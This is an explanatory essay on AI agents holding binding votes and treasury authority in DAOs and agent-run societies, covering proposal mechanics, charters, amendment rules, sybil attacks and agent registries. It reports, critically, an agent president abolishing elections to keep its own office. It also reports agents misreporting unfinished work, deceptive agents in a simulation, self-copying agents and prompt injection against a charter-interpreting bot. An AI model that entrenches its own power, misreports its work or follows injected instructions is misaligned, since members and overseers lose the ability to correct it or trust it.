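# Binding collective decisions and spending by autonomous AI agents: how the institutions work and how they fail

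## What it means to give AI agents binding authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change, copy or stop it. A few organisations now let AI agents hold seats, vote on shared business and spend shared money, and software carries out whatever passes. Agents in such an organisation have binding authority, which means they can make decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval.

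The usual way to give AI agents binding authority is through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose votes control the assets in a set of smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that holds assets and runs its rules automatically. The members' shared assets are called the treasury. A seat is a membership unit that carries one vote, and a member can buy it, earn it or receive it as a grant. In most large DAOs, the members are people and the seats are tokens, which trade much as shares do. The question is whether binding authority can work when the members are machines, and which of its failures also occur when shareholders vote.

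Anons DAO, for example, admits only registered AI agents as bidders and voters. Suppose one agent proposes sending 1 ETH (a unit of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) from the treasury to a software builder. The member agents have two days to vote. If more votes are for the proposal than against it, a contract delays the payment for one more day, and then anyone can trigger it, though no person has approved it. The guide that Anons DAO publishes for agents gives this transfer as a sample action, but that isn't evidence that agents have yet paid anyone this way.

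### The path of a proposal

Under the Anons rules, an agent needs one seat and an entry in a public registry of AI agents to submit a proposal. A proposal consists of instructions to smart contracts (send this sum to that address, change that setting) and a description in plain words. The description is for the voters, but the code doesn't ensure that it matches the instructions the contracts run. An operator can stop its own agent, but nobody has to approve a member's proposal before it goes to a vote.

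A block or two later (a few seconds), the contract records voting power for this proposal in a snapshot. An agent that buys a seat after the snapshot cannot use it on this vote. Anons holders also have to activate their votes by assigning them to themselves, so an agent that owns a seat but has skipped this step cannot use it either.

Voting then runs for 48 hours, during which other members can stop the proposal. Most DAOs set a quorum, which is the minimum number of votes needed for a result to count, and an approval threshold, which is the share of votes cast that a proposal needs to pass. Anons DAO has a quorum of one vote and requires only more votes in favour than against, so a single agent can pass a proposal if nobody else votes.

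A proposal can also win a majority and still fail for lack of a quorum, and DAOs can differ in which votes count toward one. In February 2026, a member of Gnars DAO, an action-sports group, requested 0.25 ETH and $900 to improve its documentation (wallet 0xaaed...fda824, 2026, *Gnars Revamp*). The vote was 324 for and 136 against, about 70% approval, but the proposal failed because it needed 599 votes. That threshold evidently counted only votes in favour, since 264 abstentions brought the total to 724.

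A proposal that passes in Anons DAO enters a queue behind a timelock, a compulsory delay before execution, which here lasts 24 hours. The guide presents the delay as time for review, but it is useful only if someone can act during it. The guide lists "Canceled" as a possible state for a proposal but doesn't say who has the right to cancel one.

Once the timelock expires, anyone can call the function that executes the proposal. The instructions run together, and if one fails, they all fail. If they succeed, the payment can't be reversed, and someone who spots an error a minute later can do little more than ask the recipient to return the money. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, lists this irreversibility among the reasons connecting an agent to a blockchain is more dangerous than connecting it to an ordinary web service, where mistakes usually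 do little harm.

### How much authority

Organisations have given agents very different amounts of power, and one current example of each arrangement shows the range:

1. Agents advise. In ETHGlobal's *AI Treasury Council*, a 2026 hackathon project, AI agents with fixed roles such as optimist and pessimist debate a treasury proposal, and the token holders then vote.
2. Agents vote as a person's delegate. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, on the large DAO Arbitrum, gives each user an agent that votes by the user's stated preferences, and the user can override it by voting manually.
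3. Agents vote in their own right under a human veto. Neuralia's *Citizenship* lets AI "citizens" submit proposals and vote, but puts the protection of operators above any request from a citizen, committee or public process.
4. Agents decide and spend with no veto, as in Anons DAO.

It is hard to say how many agents have binding authority, and figures from companies that sell the service are a poor guide. Event Horizon claims to have mobilised over $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals in nine DAOs. That looks like a running total that counts the same tokens again at every vote, and it averages roughly $700,000 per proposal. Almost all of the voting power in the company's Arbitrum pool came from 7 million tokens that Arbitrum DAO itself lent in September 2024, rather than from users. Before the company moved to AI agents, it reported 583 holders of its voter pass but an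 average of only about 15 voters on its last five proposals. There is no obvious reason why the number of accounts should be a better guide to the number of voters when the accounts belong to software.

ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?* repeats a claim by Sean Neville, who runs the financial technology company Catena Labs, that "non-human identities" in financial services outnumber human employees 96 to 1. A non-human identity need not be an AI agent, so this ratio does not measure how common agents are.

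Agents can have spending power without a vote, although the list above treats the two as if they always came together. Brenner Axiom's *DAO-Funded AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which agents propose work and spend within budgets that people have approved, but cannot vote. Such an agent can move money every hour without deciding how much is available. Algithami's survey sorts systems by how directly the agent is involved in transactions: reading the ledger, preparing a transaction, executing under delegated powers, signing on its own, and working with other agents on all of these. Signing is the decisive step because whoever holds a blockchain account's signing key controls what is in the account. An organisation can therefore be careful about which agents may vote but careless about which hold signing keys, or the reverse.

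### Three senses of "binding"

A vote is technically binding when the code executes it, legally binding when a court would enforce it, and socially binding when the members comply with it. Much confusion comes from assuming that a vote binding in one sense is binding in the others.

ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, labels votes that trigger code "Executable" and those that don't "Social." ENS members used Social votes to remove one director of the ENS Foundation and elect another. Those votes took effect because people acted on them, since no smart contract can make somebody a director.

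Members of the same DAO also approved a payment that failed because the contract held too little money. Three ENS working groups won funding in social votes, and slobo.eth (2025), in *[EP 6.29] [Executable] Collective Working Group Funding Request (Oct 2025)* bundled their requests into one executable payment of 959,000 USDC (a token that tracks the dollar) and 15 ETH, which passed. On January 25, 2026, an automatic top-up for a different set of payments moved about 616,000 USDC. When the working groups' money fell due, the timelock held only about 505,000 USDC, so the payment could not go through, even though nobody had attacked the DAO or changed their mind.

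Juno Network's *Prop 373* asked voters to endorse a platform for AI agents as part of the network's infrastructure. It requested no funds and "does not execute code", so a yes vote has only social force and binds people only to the extent that they feel bound by it.

Legal rules can also conflict with what the code allows. Under a set of DAO bylaws on Goverland, a site for DAO voting, a director must approve any expenditure above $25,000 before anyone may execute the proposal. If the smart contract does not check for this approval, a $30,000 payment would go through without it, in breach of the bylaws, and the ledger would show the payment as valid. A court might order someone to make good the loss, but it would first need to identify a person or a legally recognised organisation. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran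 and colleagues, 2026) names only a few places where a DAO can register as a legal entity, such as Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands.

The gap between technical and legal authority is wider for AI agents, because an agent has no legal standing of its own and cannot make an enforceable contract. The agents in the Anons example have full technical authority to pay the builder 1 ETH, but if the builder takes it and delivers nothing, they have nobody to sue and no legal capacity to bring a suit.

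Social standing may be the last thing an AI agent gains. In March 2026 an agent called Jmai submitted a *Motion to Formally Recognize AI Agents as Participating Members of Sneed DAO* to that group, which also votes by blockchain. Jmai reported that it had already registered a name, tipped other users in tokens and voted on forum posts with its own stake. The software already allowed it to take part, and it was asking the members to accept it as one of them.

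### The case for an "Agentic DAO"

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) defines an "Agentic DAO" as a DAO whose voting members are AI agents, either instead of humans or alongside them. Xu's example is a network that rents out computing power. Its members would vote on prices and upgrades, with votes weighted by the computing power they supply, the reputation they have earned or the tokens they hold. The treasury would pay for shared infrastructure and insure against failures. Xu expects the most effective behaviour to gain influence over time, but bases this on the design and gives no data from a working system. People who find the idea attractive usually have one of three more practical complaints: human members don't vote, humans are slow, or agents need to pay for things.

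The complaint about low voter turnout has the most evidence. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of around 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites rates as low as 20–30% of token holders on critical votes, and proposes moving in steps from human evaluation of proposals to a DAO run entirely by AI agents. But *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found average participation of about 64% in a family of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain, though it measured the share of voting power that took part, which a few large holders can raise by themselves.

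Low turnout (the share of eligible votes that members cast) hands decisions to very few people. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier work on the lending protocol Compound, where on average as few as three voters controlled a majority of the votes cast. If a fifth of a DAO's votes are cast and three wallets hold just over half of those, the three decide the outcome with about 10% of all the votes. If every inactive holder had an agent that voted as the holder would have, the three would be a small minority. This seems to be the best argument for AI voters, and the delegate arrangement, in which the holder can still overrule the agent, is enough to achieve it.

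The agents also need to be independent of one another. DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* reports that the number of voters fell that year in several of the largest DAOs, while the number of votes cast rose in all six it examined. This suggests that more holders were lending their votes to professional delegates. Pahari and colleagues, who studied 48 DAOs, likewise conclude that delegation, which is meant to raise participation, helps to concentrate power. If thousands of holders use agents from one supplier, turnout will look high, but the supplier may control a majority of the votes.

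Overload, the usual explanation for absent voters, fits the 2025 figures badly. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) measures overload as the number of proposals per active voter. Proposals fell by at least 60% in all six DAOs, yet median participation still fell in five of them. Perhaps many holders simply don't care to vote, in which case an agent that votes for them casts a ballot that doesn't reflect any opinion of theirs. ForkLog quotes the blockchain entrepreneur Trent McConaghy as saying that with AI delegates "we'd always get quorum". He is no doubt right, but a quorum is meant to show that enough members took an interest, and it no longer shows that if software always meets it.

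When the problem is that proposals are hard to read, advice from AI may be enough. Jansen and Verdot report a study by Chen and colleagues in which simulations suggested that AI recommendations could raise turnout by around 40%. The effect may be smaller in practice, because real voters are harder to motivate than simulated ones. Either way, people still cast the votes, so the AI gains no authority.

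Speed is a weaker reason to give agents binding authority than it sounds. Agents work around the clock and can read a proposal in seconds, but Anons DAO, which has no human voters, still takes three days from proposal to payment. Its designers could have cut that to minutes, but they kept the delay for the same reason human DAOs have one. A compromised agent can act before anyone notices, as the ForkLog article points out.

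The need to pay for services is a different kind of reason for giving agents authority. Xu argues that an agent may want to buy a single answer from another AI model for $0.001, and a card processor with a minimum fee of $0.30 would charge 300 times that price. A person also can't sensibly approve millions of such purchases. This is a good argument for giving an agent a wallet but a weak one for giving it a vote, since people can set daily limits and lists of permitted transactions on the programmable wallets that Xu describes.

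Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the whole direction. In February 2026, responding to a developer who had described an agent that supports itself financially and copies itself, he called the current output of such agents "slop" and said that more powerful ones would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome", ForkLog reported. Xu wants agents to be economic peers of humans, but takes the danger seriously enough to ask for several independent signatures on large transactions, emergency pauses and kill-switches under human jurisdiction. An Agentic DAO with all of these safeguards would be subject to a human veto, so its agents would have less authority than Anons DAO already gives its members.

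## Charters: who writes the rules and who can change them

A human veto or kill-switch lasts only as long as the rules that provide for it, and somebody can usually change those rules. An organisation's founding rules are its charter, which may be text, code or both. The charter sets out the organisation's purpose, the powers of certain members or officers, and the limits on those powers. It also needs an amendment rule, which determines who can change the charter and how, and an interpreter, the person or body that decides what a clause means when members disagree. The amendment rule and the interpreter matter most for capture (lasting control of an organisation by a faction that uses it for its own ends), because a faction that controls either one can rewrite or reinterpret the rest of the charter.

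### Text and code

Suppose a charter lets an agent spend up to 10 ETH a month on maintenance. If the rule is text, someone has to decide whether a new logo counts as maintenance, and whether spending 10 ETH on January 31 and another 10 on February 1 respects the limit. If the rule is code, the contract has no way to check whether a payment is for a logo or a repair, so it allows both. It will also pay out 20 ETH over those two days if its counter resets on the first of the month, whether or not the programmer meant to allow this.

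In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider calls a rule deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result, as when 51% of the vote wins. A judge's ruling is nondeterministic. Schneider thinks working governments always mix the two. Deterministic rules reassure people that no interested party can bend them, but once a rule is clear, someone will find a way to follow it while defeating its purpose.

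The builder of Rappterbook, a network of AI agents, chose a constitution written in prose. Rappterbook's *Constitutions, Not Specs* (2026) puts its length at 192 kilobytes, roughly 30,000 words, and argues that agents need reasons as well as rules so that they can handle situations nobody foresaw. One clause of the constitution protects agents from deactivation without due process. A program could check that a deactivation went through three required steps, but not that the process was fair. The argument is plausible, though such a long text also gives an agent many passages to choose from when it has to justify a decision.

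### 1F916: seven rules and a landlord

1F916 is a forum for AI agents, named after the Unicode number of the robot-face emoji. Its constitution has seven rules:

1. The society is for agents, and nobody will ever add an interface for humans.
2. Any agent may become a citizen, whatever model or hardware it uses.
3. A citizen's identity is a secret key, which the forum issues once. Whoever holds the key is the citizen.
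4. Each citizen gets one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day.
5. The software blocks near-duplicate posts but doesn't filter opinions.
6. Citizens earn karma (a score) and cannot vote for themselves.
7. The accounts are public, as a test of whether agents can cover the forum's costs.

Rules 3 and 4 deal with problems specific to software. An agent can write without tiring, so the forum limits how many posts it can make. An agent also has no face or passport, so the forum identifies it by a key, and anyone who copies the key can act as that citizen. The post limit applies to each key, so an operator who registers more than one can post more.

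None of the seven rules covers amendment or interpretation, but the project's documentation covers both. A citizen proposes a change in a post, others argue about it, and the forum's maintainer "applies what survives" and gives reasons in public. The maintainer is itself an AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude. The procedure includes no vote, so the maintainer decides which arguments have survived. A human "landlord" ranks above the maintainer and holds the domain name, the hosting account, the credentials and a veto.

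According to the documentation, the society governs itself and the landlord "stays out of the room", but the credentials make it easy for the landlord to break that promise. The project publishes its code so that anyone can verify the constitution's guarantees, but reading the code doesn't prove that the server runs the same version. Only the landlord and the maintainer can install a new version.

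### The Persistent State: silence is not consent

An agent called castellan founded the Persistent State on September 5, 2026, on a public message board for AI agents. It is mainly a register of agents, meant to outlast the sessions in which they signed it. Its *Constitution* consists of articles, numbered 0 to 8, that agents contributed in their own words.

Several of the articles are meant to stop agents from reporting work they haven't done. Article 1 requires "an observable receipt" or the operator's explicit assent for every change an agent claims to have made. Under Article 4, an agent that reports a fix must cite the number that changed or admit that it guessed. Article 7 contains much the same rule, written as a joke about chickens.

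The articles don't define the president's powers or provide a way to amend anything. The president, castellan, has supplied both by decree. In the founding declaration, castellan promised to stop posting until five others replied, a promise meant for the posting limits then in force. The board's host, which is not a member of the State, later relaxed those limits. In *Decree No. 1 of the Provisional President*, castellan (2026) dropped the promise because of this change and called doing so "the first act of interpretation".

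Under the State's Article 8, an agent is bound only by obligations that it accepted in writing, silence is not consent, and any member may leave. The president, castellan, adopted this rule for everyone else. Its wording came from a post by arena-agent-msk, an agent that had not yet joined, according to *Founding Declaration, Amendment 1, Addendum* (castellan, 2026).

The clause protects members against new duties but gives them no power over the president. When ten agents had signed, castellan (2026), in *Confirmation of the Presidency*, allowed 48 hours for objections and promised to list each one and answer it once. Silence would count as no objection, not as consent. But the procedure gave objections no effect, so the State would have kept the same president even if all ten agents had objected.

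arena-agent-msk, by then a citizen, did object, and asked for a fixed term or a renewal vote. In reply, castellan (2026) agreed that authority runs from the citizens to the president and accepted that the president can resign in one line. It refused the vote, because the ban on elections "is not reopened by objection or by petition".

The Persistent State's *You just arrived* reports 11 citizens and describes the currency as a game, so little is at stake here. castellan has a human operator, but The Persistent State's *About* page discloses only that this person exists and permits the project, so it is hard to tell how much of this constitution is an agent's work.

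### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, humans judge

AgentCity is a far more elaborate design, for an economy of agents on a blockchain. It grew out of *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. A "logic monopoly" exists when a group of agents plans, carries out and evaluates its own work with no outside check. AgentCity splits these functions among agents, software and humans.

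An agent can propose dividing a job into tasks, each with a budget and a deadline. The proposal needs at least five sponsors. The agents then debate it and rank the options, and the vote counts if at least 60% of them take part. Software checks the winning option's budget, whether agents with the required abilities exist, whether the plan keeps the three functions separate, and whether the tasks fit together. A clerk agent enters the approved values into a standard contract, and a final check compares the contract with those values item by item. Other agents bid for the tasks, and the contract controls each step of the work and the payment.

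When something goes wrong, a panel of at least five humans can freeze operations, amend the constitution and impose penalties. The penalties fall on the agent's human owner, who has put down a deposit and, unlike the agent, has legal standing.

The rules form three tiers. Foundational contracts determine who may take part and what the economy is for. Meta-contracts set the procedures for legislating, executing and judging. People write both tiers, and agents can't change them. Agents write only the operational contracts at the bottom, which assign particular work. The designers concede that the self-government they claim for agents covers tasks but not institutional reform.

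They also claim that unconstitutional legislation is "impossible, not merely punishable". That is true only of the four points the software checks. A plan could pass all four and still set requirements that only one owner's agents meet, although a separate limit on how much work one agent can win might restrain it later. The design also assumes that its four clerk agents are honest, including the one that turns approved plans into contracts.

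The designers published a pre-registered experiment in April 2026, with their predictions fixed in advance. The main part has 200 agents, of which 60% have cooperative personas, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. They play 200 rounds under four versions of the rules, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs of each version. Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc, and remove 20 agents with high reputations. The designers predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the project's milestones under the full system and less than 40% without rules. A second part varies the population from 50 to 1,000.

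The only completed tests in that publication are pilots with five agents, and no later results appear to be public. We would learn little about charters even from a clear success, because a program with fixed decision rules replaces the human panel and the agents have no opportunity to amend the upper tiers.

### Who fills the gaps

No charter covers every case, and economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that two parties can't write down what should happen in every possible future. It then matters who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart call this the residual right of control, and it belongs to whoever owns the asset.

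On this account, an agent organisation's real government lies in its infrastructure. In 1F916, the landlord owns the domain and the hosting account. In the Persistent State, castellan keeps the register. In AgentCity, a human panel decides unforeseen cases. The member agents don't hold the residual right in any of the three.

One of the Persistent State's permanent rules is that it never levies anything. Within a day or so, it had opened an exchange for paid tasks, where the clerk is entitled to one coin from each settled task, though the State waives the fee for now. castellan explains that fees exist only for work, so membership remains free. This reading is reasonable, but castellan is president of the body that would collect the fee.

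Schneider now suggests, "quite reluctantly", that each community write a constitution in plain language and give it to an AI agent with administrative powers, which would fill the gaps. He used to argue that online communities needed to run on deterministic software, with modules for functions such as voting out an administrator, because otherwise power would drift to the people who know how to run servers. But such systems proved hard to build, and people gamed the DAOs that used them. He changed his mind because Anthropic governs Claude with an essay of nearly 30,000 words rather than a list of commands, and because users of the agent software OpenClaw have found that agents can run technical systems from ordinary instructions.

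The attraction is that people who can't program could write and change their own rules. Schneider has started to build such a bot. *Switch to LLM-driven agent with zero hard-coded governance logic* describes an update that removed every built-in check on users and roles, so the model infers from the charter's text who has power. The trial charter, *Community Governance Constitution* (Schneider 2026), gives a single administrator the final say on everything, including what the charter means and when to amend it. It was written only for testing, but it shows that a constitutional agent will carry out a dictator's decisions as readily as an assembly's.

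If a model interprets the charter, a member could manipulate it through prompt injection, wording a proposal so that the model follows it as an instruction instead of weighing it as a request. The firm behind the model can also retrain it and so change how it reads the charter without changing the text. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that AI firms already train the models, own the infrastructure and revise the terms of use on their own. As a comparison, she cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million in funding but was not consulted when Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

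One partial remedy is to require the bot to ask the members what a clause means when it is seriously ambiguous, and to record their answer as a precedent. The bot would also have to stop if two-thirds of the members voted to halt its action during an appeal. The halt would need to be enforced in code, because otherwise the bot would be interpreting the rule meant to restrain it.

### Amendment and entrenchment

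A rule is entrenched if members cannot change it, or can change it only with a larger majority than usual. Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, entrenched its Foundation Documents, such as its Social Contract. Version 1.7 of its constitution required a 3:1 majority to replace them, so if 400 developers voted, at least 300 had to be in favour.

A safeguard is weak if the clause that creates it is easy to change. Debian's constitution contains the list of protected documents. If a simple majority could amend that list, 201 of the 400 could remove the Social Contract from it and then rewrite the document as they pleased. Debian prevents this by requiring a 3:1 majority for constitutional amendments as well.

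The Persistent State removed a safeguard in this way on its first afternoon. At 16:56 UTC castellan posted a decree that included an electoral law, and deleted it minutes later. The replacement, The Persistent State's *Decree No. 2, Amendment 1*, suspended elections until five citizens had signed, on the sensible ground that two could not hold a credible vote. It also promised that the State would never delete anything again. Decree No. 3 then abolished elections altogether. The Persistent State's *Decrees* page lists it as post 331 on the board, when there were still only two citizens besides the president. The fifth citizen signed at post 424, too late for the amendment to restore elections.

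The ban rested on the claim that agents don't persist long enough to form an electorate. That fifth citizen, boka-ops, objected that some do if their operators save their files. The Persistent State's *Decree No. 4* accepted the criticism but kept the ban on the new ground that the president is a clerk, and clerks need audits rather than elections. Boka-ops had recommended this. But the president who would have faced the election had the power to cancel it. The whole sequence took less than 70 minutes, and an honest public record of every step did not prevent it.

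Letting members vote on amendments is the obvious protection, but how well it works depends on who drafts the amendments. In the agent society Biosphere3, any agent can suggest an amendment. The mayor combines the suggestions into a draft, which all agents must approve by vote (*5.7.1 Constitution and Autonomy*). The mayor therefore has considerable control over what the agents vote on.

The case for entrenching a rule is strongest where members would have a personal interest in changing it. AgentCity doesn't let agents decide how quickly their reputations fade, because agents with bad records would want theirs to fade faster. The AgentCity paper cites a simulation by Fraga-Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive when no institution protected the reputation system.

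Under AgentCity's default settings, the common fund takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. The agents can't close the gap by raising fees, because only humans can change them. A reserve of $500,000 would last between ten and eleven months. The designers expect the humans to adjust the settings, and perhaps they would, but the deficit means the fund needs an amendment from the outset.

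National constitutions offer the longest record of how such choices turn out. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) analysed constitutions since 1789 and found that a typical one lasts about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many people took part in making them, if they were relatively easy to amend, and if they were detailed. The finding on amendment counts against heavy entrenchment, because people who can't amend a constitution may replace it. The finding on detail is more surprising, since a short, general text might be expected to adapt better. The book explains it by arguing that groups that bargain over details learn more about each other and have more invested in the result.

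These are correlations among states. One important difference with agent organisations is that anyone may copy 1F916's code and start a rival forum with different rules the same day, whereas replacing a national constitution usually takes a political crisis. A charter that lasts is also not necessarily a good one. The Persistent State's ban on elections could last for as long as castellan's operator pays for the server.

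An expiry date is another way to deal with old mistakes. Stanger describes local AI systems, run by bodies such as a county historical society, whose charters end after three years unless the board votes to renew them. Removing a bad rule then doesn't require a majority. But good rules expire too, and in DAOs where most members don't vote, a spending limit could lapse because of low turnout. It seems safer to let an agent's powers expire and keep the limits on those powers in force until someone amends them.

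## Membership: one agent, many copies

A vote to amend a charter needs a list of voters, which is hard to draw up for AI agents. When the Persistent State briefly made elections depend on having five citizens, one operator could have supplied all five by running the same software under five names.

A rule of "one agent, one vote" requires a way to count agents, which don't come in natural units as people do. Suppose an agent consists of a model, some instructions, a file of memories and a signing key, and its operator copies it onto nine more machines. If each running program counts as a member, there are now ten members. If each key counts, there is one, but the operator can generate nine more keys in less than a second. If each model counts, thousands of unrelated customers of one AI company share a single vote. If memories distinguish one member from another, the ten copies start as one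 member and gradually become ten, but it's unclear how long that takes.

The operator can also restart the agent with an empty memory, or replace the model and keep the key. The member keeps its name on the list but may vote differently. Using the key as the identity, as 1F916 does, makes membership easy to check. However, a signing key is what Algithami calls a "bearer asset", like a banknote, so an operator can sell a seat by handing over the key, without the ledger recording the sale.

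Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) that the freedom to reproduce would need adapting for AIs. A child takes about 18 years to become a voter, but an operator can add a thousand agents in an afternoon. If a society allows unrestricted copying and gives each copy an equal vote, whoever can pay for the most computers controls the majority. Giving an agent and its copies one shared vote would remove the voting advantage of copying, but someone would have to identify which members are copies.

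### Douceur's result

In a sybil attack, one party gains influence by posing as many members. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to tell whether members are distinct when they know each other only through messages and no central authority vouches for them. A member can then only test whether a newcomer has some scarce resource, such as computing power.

Suppose the test is a puzzle that takes the weakest honest computer a minute to solve. An attacker with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 members. If newcomers can take the test at different times, even the weakest computer can pass as any number of members by repeating it. Similarly, if any three members can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, three who collude can admit as many false members as they like, and so can one attacker who holds three memberships.

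Douceur concluded that without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible under realistic conditions. The result predates AI agents and applies equally to a person with several email accounts. But a false member once needed a person behind it to hold a conversation or defend a proposal. Copies of an agent can do both themselves, so they would all pass an entrance test of ability.

### What an ERC-8004 registration proves

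The nearest thing to a public roll of AI agents is the identity registry of ERC-8004, a standard for smart contracts that launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on other networks within days. Registration works as follows:

1. An account calls the contract's "register" function. The contract creates a token with the next number in sequence. The token is the agent's identity, and whoever holds it owns the agent.
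2. The owner adds a link to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can do this immediately, later or never.
3. The contract records a payment address. By default this is the owner's address. To use another, the owner needs a signature that proves control of it.
4. The owner can sell the token or give it away. The contract then clears the payment address, but the agent's number and its past reviews go to the new owner.

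The registry doesn't require a deposit, so the main cost is the network's transaction charge. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured this charge for posting a review of an agent, a roughly similar transaction. The median was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and $0.0027 on Base. Registering may cost more because it stores more data, but even at ten times the Base price, a thousand entries would cost $27.

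A registry entry proves that someone controls the key to the account that holds it. It doesn't prove that the holder is an AI, since a person with a wallet can call the registration function too. It also doesn't prove that the agent is independent of other agents, or that its operator has only one agent. A single transaction on Ethereum created 182 entries. A DAO that admits only registered agents, as Anons DAO does, therefore can't assume that each member is a separate agent.

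Names don't show whether entries belong to the same operator, because the registry doesn't require names to be unique. Several entries are named "Clawdia". They may be one operator's copies, or several people may have liked the same name. Finding them all at one address would suggest a single owner, but separate addresses would prove little, because one person can have any number of addresses.

Ethereum's *ERC 8004* acknowledges that sybil attacks can still inflate the reputations of fake agents, and that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. An earlier draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), *ERC-8004*, tied each agent to a web domain but left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent. In a forum discussion, *ERC-8004*, one developer suggested linking each entry to a decentralised identifier (one that needs no central issuer)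 and checking that no two entries shared it. That would prevent two agents from claiming the same identifier, but an operator could still create a new one for every copy.

### How many operators there are

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 agent registrations on Ethereum, BSC and Base up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. People may reserve an identity before building the agent, so these entries aren't necessarily fraudulent. But a DAO that gave every entry a vote would also give votes to these placeholders.

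In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) examined the first 10,000 entries, which all appeared within 7.7 hours. The entries belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest holders had 51.4% of the entries. If each entry had one vote, those ten wallets could have outvoted the other 384.

Wallet counts can overstate or understate how concentrated ownership is. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for others, looked like a dominant owner because it received 6,975 entries on Base, but it passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. The top 1% of wallets held 12.1% of entries on BSC and 58.5% on Ethereum, which suggests that BSC has a much broader membership, but two template texts accounted for 85.2% of the BSC agents with usable descriptions. These agents could belong to many customers of the same trading service or to one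 operator with many wallets, and a DAO couldn't tell which from the registry.

In a later count, *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 386,665 identities on 26 networks on August 3, 2026. Their figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those of Xiong and colleagues from May, so the two counts evidently used different methods and can't be compared to measure growth. Jin and colleagues also sampled 746 of the registry's 20,922 identities that advertise tools for other agents, and traced them to 605 wallets. A sample this small misses most wallet sharing, because an operator with 20 of these identities would appear in it less than once on average.

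Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found its database exposed, and it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner (*Hacking Moltbook*, 2026). The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple script could have created millions. The site also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through a script.

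That average doesn't show how unevenly the agents were spread among owners. One owner with a script could have had more agents than thousands of other owners combined. Moltbook's agents also had no treasury to vote on, so their owners had less reason to create fake voters than DAO members would.

### Why votes end up following money

An organisation that can't count its members can count their tokens instead. If nobody can gain or lose votes by splitting or merging wallets, voting weight has to be proportional to holdings. Let *w(x)* be the voting weight of a wallet with *x* tokens. The condition means that *w(x + y) = w(x) + w(y)* for any two holdings. A wallet with *n* tokens can become *n* wallets with one token each, so *w(n) = n × w(1)*. Similarly, half a token has half the weight of a whole one, and so on for every fraction. Since weights can't be negative, a larger holding never has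 less weight than a smaller one. Holdings that aren't fractions must therefore follow the same proportion, because their weight lies between the weights of fractions arbitrarily close on either side.

Square-root voting, a proposed way to restrain large holders, fails this test. A wallet with 100 tokens has √100 = 10 votes, but 100 wallets with one token each have 100 votes. Dividing the 100 tokens equally among *m* wallets gives 10√*m* votes, so four wallets double the holder's votes. A cap on votes per wallet has the same weakness. If votes rise faster than holdings, small holders gain by merging instead.

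In 1946, the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed square-root voting for an assembly of nations, with each country's votes based on the square root of its population. The rule is much safer for nations than for AI agents, because a country can't divide itself into 100 countries before a vote.

In the 1760s, an East India Company stockholder with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much more they owned. Large holders got around this limit by lending £500 lots to friends before contested elections, so £5,000 of stock could produce ten votes instead of one. Parliament responded in 1767 by requiring stockholders to own their stock for six months before voting. In 1773 it extended this to a year, raised the minimum holding to £1,000 and gave the largest holders up to four votes.

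A waiting period worked against the stockholders partly because they had to trust their friends for longer, and a friend might sell the stock or vote the wrong way. An operator with 100 agents doesn't have this problem, because the operator holds all the keys and can replace any agent that votes the wrong way.

Proportional weight removes the reward for false names but gives up equality among members. Vincent Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) examines rules that keep equality and are false-name-proof, meaning that no voter ever gains by casting extra votes under other names. With two options, the best such rule that treats both options alike is to choose an option if everyone who votes supports it, and otherwise to flip a fair coin, so a coin flip would decide even a vote of 999 to 1. If a larger majority gave an option a better chance of winning, its supporters would have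 a reason to invent more voters.

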